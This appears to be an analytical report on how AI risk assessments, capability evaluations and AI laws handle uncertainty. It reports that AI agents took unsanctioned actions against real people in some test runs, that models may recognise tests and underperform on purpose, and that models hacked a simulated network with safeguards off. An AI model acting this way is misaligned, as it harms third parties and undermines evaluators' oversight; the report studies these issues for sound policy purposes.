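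The United Nations report gives no likelihood or confidence grade for any of its findings. Its executive summary says that AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, a count that anyone can check. It also warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The word "may" is the only sign that this warning is a different kind of claim from the protein count.

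Near the end, the panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy
- its effect on jobs
- the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- its environmental effects
- the global supply chain for AI
- whether the existing rules and other governance measures work
- AI's long-term effects on individuals and societies

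The list is useful because the panel explains several of the gaps, which need different remedies. Productivity forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and what new tasks it will create. Estimates of environmental effects lack standard measurement, which governments could address by requiring developers to report their energy and water use.

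But the panel calls these "example areas", so readers cannot assume that it is confident about everything else. Loss of control is not among them, although the panel writes elsewhere that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. The panel could be confident that no such methods exist and still have no idea how likely a loss of control is.

The economic findings contain more numbers, but one of them is defined inconsistently. The panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters on total factor productivity in the United States. According to the main text, the median forecast is that AI will contribute roughly 1.2% a year by 2030. According to a footnote, 1.2% is the growth rate of total factor productivity itself, which would include growth from every other cause. The survey's figure is about twelve times the 0.1 percentage point that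 CBO assumes, but the two measure the same thing only if the main text is correct.

According to the same footnote, most of the disagreement is within scenarios rather than between them, meaning that experts who assume the same rate of AI progress still expect different economic results. Better forecasts of AI's capabilities would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Officials would learn more from research on how firms and labour markets respond.

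### Graded judgments about cyber attacks

The NCSC has the clearest convention of the bodies considered here. It uses the British intelligence yardstick whenever it makes a judgment or prediction. Its six key judgments in May 2025 contain seven graded statements, of which five are "almost certain", one is "highly likely" and one is a "realistic possibility".

The high grades partly reflect how broad the claims are. For example, the assessment rates it as almost certain that insufficient cyber security will increase opportunities for attackers to misuse AI. Few people would dispute this, and it does not help a company decide how much to spend. Some of the more specific judgments appear only in the body of the assessment, and two of them can be compared with later events.

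The NCSC judged that for skilled attackers who can adapt AI models or build their own, AI will "highly likely enhance zero-day discovery and exploitation techniques to 2027". A zero-day is a software flaw for which no fix exists, and "highly likely" means a probability of 80% to 90%. Events in 2026 support the technical part of this judgment. According to the United Nations panel, advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

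However, developers and defenders used AI to find these flaws, whereas the judgment was about attackers. The judgment was also easy to satisfy, because any improvement in technique would count as "enhancing" it.

The NCSC's other, bolder judgment was that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely in the period to 2027, which means a chance of about 25% to 35%. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model for most of the work in a spying campaign, but people still chose the targets and approved key steps. The NCSC's tone had changed by December 2026, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described the progress of advanced models as changing the risks for all organisations.

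Even if a fully automated attack has now occurred, that alone would not prove the judgment wrong. It is also hard to tell which attacks would count, because the NCSC did not specify how sophisticated an "advanced" attack must be, whether a successful attack on a test network would qualify, or whether "to 2027" includes that year. In the next sentence, the NCSC wrote without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". A reader who remembered that sentence would have prepared as if this were certain rather than about twice as likely as not.

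The NCSC is better at stating the conditions its estimates depend on. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or did not change. It also explained the reasoning behind one of its firmest claims. Because there was only a "remote chance" (at most 5%) that everyone would have AI tools for defence by 2027, a divide between well-protected and vulnerable systems was "almost certain" (at least 95%). The two probabilities are consistent, so a critic can challenge the premise and see how the conclusion would change.

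The assessment gives no confidence levels, although British analysts have a method for producing them. The closest substitute is a general warning that "technical surprise is likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance, but readers do not learn which judgments a surprise would affect. The assessment also does not report any disagreement among the analysts or the outside experts they consulted.

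An assessment's stated likelihood can be lost before it reaches the public. In a 2026 speech, the NCSC's chief executive warned that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI. The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), omits "likely" and describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will" in the headline and "likely" in the opening sentence.

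### An urgent notice about cryptography

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. According to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the breakthroughs may present a serious risk to encryption, but that the danger is neither imminent nor pervasive.

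Officials therefore said firmly that the weakness exists and gave a rough idea of its severity, timing and extent, but they did not use the yardstick. "Not imminent" could mean that an attack is unlikely this month or unlikely this decade, and a bank planning to replace its systems needs to know which.

The vagueness allowed readers to draw opposite conclusions. The prime minister's office cited the NSA for the view that the danger was not imminent, while *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the US government saw no immediate threat but that the NSA disagreed. The confusion may have arisen because the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptographic standards. A distant threat can still require immediate action. Suppose an organisation needs five years to replace its encryption, its messages must stay secret for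 three years after they are sent, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in seven years. An attacker could record a message sent just before the replacement is finished and read it two years later, a year before it stops being sensitive. To prevent this, the organisation needed to start a year ago, even though nobody can break its encryption yet.

Officials had good reasons to withhold details, since naming the algorithms could help attackers find the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld details in their joint statement of 5 December, which announced that each had separately found weaknesses of this kind. Officials could keep the method secret and still give a graded judgment, such as "it is unlikely that criminals will be able to exploit this before 2029". But attackers would learn from a high probability that the search is worth their time.

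Officials could more safely have explained how they checked the claim. Whitehouse told journalists that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. If British mathematicians then tested it themselves, the British government's agreement with the American one is additional evidence. If they relied on the American analysis, both governments could be making the same mistake.

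## How uncertain are the results of tests on AI models?

Testers of AI models can repeat an experiment and count the results, which intelligence analysts can rarely do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The test supports a much narrower claim than "AI can now break into almost any company", though a minister could easily read it that way.

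In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a task, often with software tools and a limit on time or computing power. A person, a program or another AI model then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The score is usually the share of attempts that succeed. To infer a real danger from that score, a reader has to assume that a repeat of the test would give a similar score, that the tasks are typical of their kind, and that they require the ability that matters. The reader also has to assume that the testers drew out the model's full ability, that the model did not behave differently because it recognised a test, and that success in a simulation would carry over to the real world. A statistical interval accounts only for the uncertainty from repeating the test and, sometimes, from the choice of tasks.

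### How much can 50 attempts show?

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 50 independent attempts, or 6%. Its true success rate, meaning the share of successes over an endless series of such attempts, could be quite different. The simplest textbook interval runs from −1% to 13%, and a negative success rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and works better when successes are rare. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then

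interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 50, the interval is (0.098 ± 0.076) / 1.077, or about 2% to 16%. Over many evaluations, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

If the model never succeeds, testers can still calculate an upper limit on its true success rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 6%, so after 50 straight failures the testers can have 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 6%. To lower the limit to 1%, they would need about 300 failures in a row.

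A 6% success rate may still be dangerous if an attack needs to work only once, because the attacker can try again. At that rate, 50 more independent attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time, so the average can be badly misleading. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has asked for ideas on how evaluators can distinguish best- or worst-case performance from average reliability.

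Small samples also make it hard to compare models. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the previous version. The Wilson intervals for their success rates are 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%, respectively. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these 20 runs are weak evidence that it is.

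The institute has sometimes pointed out such limits itself. On its most difficult short hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) put GPT-5.5 ahead in its headline but reported the institute's view that the gap was within the margin of error. Testers would need about 4,200 independent tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, and the institute's whole collection has 95. Giving both models the same tasks reduces that number, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out, much as shared errors do in CBO's cost estimates.

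### Five attempts on each of ten tasks

These calculations assume the attempts are independent. Suppose the model makes its 50 attempts on ten tasks, five at each, and always solves four of the tasks and never solves the other six. It scores 20 out of 50, or 40%. One attempt at each task would also have given 40%, so the other 40 attempts add almost nothing to what the testers know about how the model would do on new tasks.

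Survey statisticians have a formula for this. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are within a task. It is 0 if two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if every attempt at a task has the same result. With *m* attempts per task,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of separate tasks that would be equally informative. The table applies this to a score of 40% from five attempts at each of ten tasks.

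| Correlation within tasks (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent number of separate tasks | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 28–54% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 25 | 23–59% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17 | 21–63% |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 17–69% |

Testers often pool repeated attempts at the same question. For example, Pipette's *GPQA Diamond*, the documentation for a service that tests compressed versions of AI models, describes a single score based on 990 answers, five for each of 198 science questions. If a model scored 60%, treating the answers as independent would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the margin should be about 5 points.

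The wider margin is right only for claims about questions outside the test. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the agency's statistical guide AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the larger population of similar questions. The model that always solves the same four tasks has a benchmark accuracy very close to 40%, but its generalized accuracy could plausibly be 20% or 65%. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a test without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions. Officials worried about a dangerous ability usually need the generalized figure, since attackers will not limit themselves to the tasks in a test.

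NIST also tested a method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. Applied to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, the method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. It depends on more assumptions, though testers can check some of them. Testers can also use it to see where the variation comes from. The models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables of data and on questions about whether arguments were valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Testers who wanted a more precise score on the table questions would therefore gain more from adding new questions than from repeating the old ones.

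In the extreme case, every run uses the same task. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber security challenge. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 5% to 14%. But the institute used several models, so the overall rate may combine very different rates for individual models. The agents also had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. The count is alarming, but it is not an estimate of how often AI agents misbehave on other tasks.

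### Do the tasks measure the danger?

Adding more tasks to a test does not help if they do not measure what evaluators want to know. In July 2026, the government bodies that test AI in nine countries and the EU published joint advice through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to justify the connection between the two. Specialists call this connection construct validity. For instance, a high score on biology exam questions does not establish that a model can help someone carry out laboratory work.

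The AI Security Institute has changed its tests for this reason. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from short hacking puzzles to "cyber ranges", which simulate whole networks. The puzzles were not realistic or complex enough, and they poorly represented defenders who watch for intruders. But ranges are slow and expensive to build, so testers who want more realism usually have to accept fewer tasks.

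Tasks also go out of date. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's figures for a test called ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, an interval around the original score would not have indicated a 61-point drop. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST now runs a testing programme that addresses part of this problem by keeping the test data from developers, so that models cannot learn the answers in advance.

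Automated graders also make errors, which matter most when success is rare. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the grader wrongly passes 2% of the failures. The reported success rate will be about 3%, and two-thirds of the reported successes will actually be failures. The international network therefore advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

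### Why a low score may be a lower bound

A model's score depends on how testers use the model. Clearer instructions, better tools or a larger budget can help it succeed at a task it previously failed, and testers call the search for good conditions "capability elicitation". Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a task with one set of instructions, then succeeds in 10 of 50 with another. The upper limit of 6% calculated from the first 50 attempts was correct for the model's success rate with the original instructions, but it was not a limit on what the model could do with better ones.

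A genuine success proves that the model can complete the task under the test conditions, but a failure may only show that the testers did not find the right approach. For example, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt in the Zero Energy tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompting.

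Elicitation can also make a score too high. Testers who keep adjusting their instructions on the same tasks may end up with instructions that work well only on those tasks. They can guard against this by setting some tasks aside for the final measurement. The international network asks testers to document each change, the reason for it and its effect, so that readers can judge how much effort went into elicitation and whether the instructions were fitted too closely to a few tasks.

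The same issue complicates comparisons, because identical instructions may happen to suit one model better than the other. The network advises always grading the models in the same way, but allowing different instructions when the aim is to find the best that each can do.

### What if the model recognises the test?

A model may notice clues that it is in a test, such as an invented company name or a network with no real users, and behave differently. This matters most when testers want to know what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Suppose a model misuses its access in 1% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests in five. Testers would see misuse in only 0.2% of runs. Running ten times as many tests would narrow the interval around 0.2%, making the wrong figure look more certain.

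Testers can make a test look more like ordinary work and see whether the results change. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Neither method gives a reliable correction factor, so it is better to report these checks separately than to adjust the score.

When a model knows it is being tested, the effect is mostly to make it look less capable than it is. It might fail on purpose, which is another reason to distrust failures, but it cannot fake a break-in to a well-defended network. However, a model that recognises a simulation might be more willing to attack, because it would be harming nobody. The Zero Energy successes are therefore good evidence of the models' ability, but not of whether they would agree to attack a real company.

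### What the official guidance covers

Official guidance is most developed for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automated grading. In January 2026 CAISI published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations, based partly on its evaluations of advanced models with American developers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond the scope of the test.

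The international network built on that draft, but its own document does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) and refers evaluators to other publications for those. These omissions are understandable in a guide for newcomers to testing, but agent tests such as Zero Energy produce some of the most worrying results, and officials need the most help with interpreting them.

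Combining several kinds of evidence is even harder. In its report on the ARIA 0.1 pilot, which combined different types of test data, NIST lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the methods it is still developing. Propagating uncertainty means working out how the uncertainty in each measurement affects the overall score. Without this, the overall score can look more certain than the measurements behind it.

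### What the Zero Energy result supports

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in an earlier range but planted none in Zero Energy, so a model cannot succeed there simply by finding one.

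The AI Security Institute was open about the limits of the test. Even the short abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of the other caveats. The table lists the main test conditions and their likely effect on the models' success, compared with an attack on a real company.

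| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Made success more likely than with the public version |
| Automated protection was running, but no security team watched or responded | Made success more likely |
| A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended | Made success more likely |
| One built-in Windows protection was off, and the latest security updates dated from before September 2026 | Probably made success more likely |
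| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate |
| The network followed many good security practices and had no neglected old systems | Made success less likely than at a poorly defended company |
| The models had no internet access and no human guidance | Probably made success less likely |

The institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have improved it. This is a fair description of what the models can do on Zero Energy. The result is not necessarily a minimum for attacks on real companies, because several conditions made the models' task easier and nobody has measured how much each one mattered.

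Twelve successes in 12 independent runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. Leaving out the twelfth run gives a lower limit of 76%, which is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the model's performance. Counting it as a failure would reduce the limit to 66%. All these figures apply to one network with one setup error, which repeat runs could not average out. They do not show how often the models would succeed on a different network.

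The comparison between models is less vulnerable to these problems, because all three faced the same range. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded there, so the newer models are almost certainly a real advance, though better prompting might have narrowed the gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the tests, also reports an improvement across a wider set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If the challenges were independent, the intervals for their success rates would be 32% to 45% and 11% to 20%, which are far apart. The lower scores are consistent with the perfect record on Zero Energy, because Irregular chose challenges that vary widely in difficulty.

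Some press coverage emphasised the fastest of the 12 runs. The headline figure in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, comes from that run, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also gives the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run helps defenders judge how little time they may have to respond, but it is a poor guide to typical performance, and the minimum tends to fall as testers add runs.

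The result also bears on OpenAI's own risk rating. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber security if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack, from start to finish, on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the institute considers its results to support the rating. Zero Energy provides direct evidence that the model can plan and carry out an attack, but only on one simulated target. It provides much less evidence that the model can exploit many real systems.

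A cautious official could conclude that, with safeguards off and nobody responding, GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably take control of a small, well-secured simulated network from a favourable starting position. The test does not establish whether the model could avoid detection, cause lasting damage or do the same with its public safeguards on. The institute also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it has not yet tested other developers' models on this range. Estimating the probability of real harm would require further evidence about attackers and defenders. In the next version of the range, the institute plans to test models that start outside the network separately from models that start inside it. This should show how much the setup error contributed to the perfect score.

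## What do AI laws and codes require developers to say about uncertainty?

The AI Security Institute chose to publish the conditions that made its Zero Energy test easier or harder. Companies that assess their own models may be less open, and the EU, California and New York have written rules about what developers of the most advanced models must disclose. All three require large developers to assess severe risks, but none specifies which words or numbers to use for likelihood.

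### The EU's definition of risk

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and how severe it would be. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that lawmakers did not explain how to combine the two. Multiplying them would treat a 50% chance of €20 million in damage the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance of €10 billion in damage, since both give an expected loss of €10 million, but a regulator might accept the first and forbid the second. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first, because it bans some uses of AI regardless of how probable the harm is. The definition also doesn't cover how confident assessors are in their estimates.

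The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives more detailed instructions. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers should deal with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Developers who sign must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive proof.

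For each risk, the company describes scenarios in which its model could cause harm, tests the model, and works out how the harm might happen. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The code lets the company express this estimate as a score, matrix or probability distribution, or in any other "adequate" format, using words, numbers or both.

| Format | Example in the code | What a reader cannot tell |
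|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" or "critical" | How much of the score reflects probability and how much reflects severity |
| Matrix in words | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" | Which probabilities "unlikely" covers |
| Matrix in numbers | A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros | How likely the true values are to lie inside the ranges |

The code's glossary defines terms such as "near miss" but not "unlikely", although other official bodies attach different ranges to that word.

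The code asks for more detail about forecasts. Companies normally divide each risk into tiers by what a model can do, and plan stronger safeguards for the higher tiers. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. Because the tiers have to be measurable, the AI Office could later compare these forecasts with what happened, as CBO does with its own.

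### How large is a safety margin?

A company that follows the code must leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about whether the model will improve after the assessment, whether testers missed some of its abilities, and whether users will get around the safeguards. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which is difficult without a record.

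The code sets no figure for the margin, whereas toxicologists customarily use a factor of 100. Suppose a company decides that it needs stronger safeguards once a model succeeds at some dangerous task in 20% of attempts. The model succeeds in 5 of 50 attempts, or 10%, and the company reports a twofold margin. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 4% to 21%, so chance variation alone could use up the whole margin, leaving no allowance for better prompting or later improvements.

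In its Model Report to the AI Office, the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, give details of the margin, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. These conditions resemble the indicators that American intelligence analysts give. If one of them occurs, the company should update the report.

The company must also supply the results of all relevant evaluations, explain how it ran and scored them, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. Five samples can show officials what sort of task the model faced but are far too few to verify a score, though officials can ask for more. Samwald and colleagues mention sample size and statistical significance only as examples of ways to show that an evaluation is sound, so a company might submit a score without an interval.

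The company must attach any available reports from independent evaluators, and officials may learn of disagreements from those reports. But the code's reporting measures do not require the company to record dissent among its own staff.

Companies can skip some duties, including certain updates, if a new model is "similarly safe" to one they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". A small test can miss a real increase in ability, though the code calls for a wide safety margin here to allow for measurement error.

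### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, reports that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027.

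The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

The AI Office could use these powers to make a company explain what it means by "moderate". But the office would probably struggle to punish a company for using the word, since the code itself offers it as an example. Outsiders are in a weaker position because companies send the full Model Report only to the AI Office, and need to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

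### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is much more precise about severity than about likelihood. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Legislators did not specify how probable a risk has to be to count as material.

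Developers of the most advanced models must publish a report when they release a new model, if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The public does not see these summaries. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed the internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

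The legislature declared that "standardized" reporting was necessary but set no standard for expressing likelihood or confidence. It did ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban could slightly discourage companies from publishing numbers, because a published figure of 2% is easier to challenge than "very low." A critic would find it hard to prove that "very low" was misleading unless the company's own files contained a much higher estimate.

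New York's RAISE Act will impose almost the same disclosure duties. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. That office could probably specify how developers should state likelihood. California's law does not give its Office of Emergency Services a general power to write rules.

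| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Developer must estimate it, in any adequate format | Developer summarises its assessments, with no set format | As in California |
| Confidence | No levels, but developer must explain some uncertainties and its safety margin | No requirement | No requirement |
| Disagreement | Developer attaches available reports from outside evaluators | Developer states how far outside evaluators were involved | As in California |
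| Conditions | Developer lists what would undo its justification | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the Act behind it is enforceable | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### "Cannot rule out" and "very low"

California lets developers put the required summaries inside larger documents, and many developers also publish risk reports under their own safety policies, so they largely choose the wording the public sees. Two phrases from 2026 could be mistaken for answers to the same question.

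Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber security. This means that the evidence had not excluded the possibility, but it does not give a likelihood. Suppose a test flags every dangerous model and 30% of safe ones. If 2% of comparable models are dangerous, a flagged model has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. If half of them are, the chance is about 77%. The developer could write "we cannot rule it out" in both cases.

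Whether a developer "cannot rule out" a risk also depends on how much testing it has done. In the earlier example, the company could not rule out a true success rate of 20% after 5 successes in 50 attempts. If it ran 500 attempts and the model succeeded in 50, the upper limit would fall to about 13%, and the company could rule out 20% under those test conditions, even though the model would be just as dangerous. A developer may therefore use the phrase because the model is dangerous or because the test was small.

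In a February 2026 report, Anthropic called the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would carry out sabotage on its own initiative "very low but not negligible". Unlike OpenAI's phrase, this is a judgment about the size of the risk, so it could be wrong. But Anthropic did not give a range for "very low", which for a catastrophe might mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. "Risk" is also ambiguous, since it can mean probability alone or probability combined with severity.

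In April Anthropic again judged the risk to be very low for Claude Mythos Preview, but higher than for its earlier models. The comparison was helpful because the label alone would not have shown the increase, but readers still could not tell how large it was.

Readers cannot conclude from these phrases that OpenAI's model was riskier than Anthropic's, because both phrases are compatible with a probability of 0.5%. OpenAI's statement was also about what its model was able to do, whereas Anthropic's was about what its models might do unprompted.

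A company can sensibly add safeguards against a risk it cannot rule out, but a regulator has to judge whether those safeguards are strong enough, which requires some idea of how large the risk is.

### Should developers choose their own format?

Suppose three companies send the AI Office their assessments of the same cyber risk. One calls it "moderate", another calls it "unlikely" with a "high" impact, and the third gives a 2–10% chance of €1–5 billion in damage. Officials cannot rank these assessments without asking each company what it meant, and they have few staff to do so. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

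Officials also need to know the total risk from all models on the market. If ten models each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. In practice the risks would often be linked, because the same attackers can use several models, so the total would probably be lower. Analysts can estimate the total and adjust for these links if developers report probabilities, but not if developers only rate each risk as "low".

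Companies that can choose their own format can also choose whichever presentation looks best, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". For example, if an AI system failed at a dangerous task in all 50 attempts, a company could truthfully report either the observed success rate of 0% or the upper limit of about 6%. It could also make a probability look smaller by counting harm per conversation rather than per year. Gasiola and colleagues write mainly about how companies classify AI systems under other parts of the Act, but the definition of risk is the same.

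There is a good case for leaving companies some freedom. Samwald and colleagues describe the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and a regulator that prescribed one method now might lock in a bad one. Some risks are also easier to quantify than others. A company can run hundreds of simulated cyber attacks and count the successes, but there is no record of past losses of control from which to calculate a frequency. If the AI Office demanded a percentage for both, the figure for loss of control might be an example of what Manski calls incredible certitude. Regulators could also compare companies' approaches to learn which kinds of estimate are most reliable.

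These arguments support letting companies choose their methods more than they support letting companies leave their terms undefined. A company with an experimental method can still tell the AI Office whether its "unlikely" means 5% or 30%, or say that it does not know.

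## Can severe AI risks be given probabilities?

A developer may not know how likely its model is to help cause a disaster. Specialists disagree about whether it should estimate a probability anyway, because the worst outcomes AI could cause have never happened.

### The dispute over numbers

The research organisation SaferAI builds numerical models of AI risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain its approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and argue that officials can compare, combine and check numbers more easily than words. American aviation rules, for example, require that faults which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators could not enforce that limit if manufacturers only described the risk as "low". It is also easier to tell whether a company was wrong if it predicted a tenfold rise in cyber damage than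 if it predicted a "significant" one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

The main objection to giving severe AI risks probabilities is that they have no base rate. Gasiola and colleagues point out that statisticians disagree about what to conclude when no disasters have been recorded. Suppose ten years pass without one. An assessor who relies only on observed frequencies would put the annual probability at zero. An assessor who started by treating every possible annual probability as equally plausible would put it at 1 in 12, or about 8%. The first approach also gives companies a reason to collect less data, since recording fewer harms would lower the estimate.

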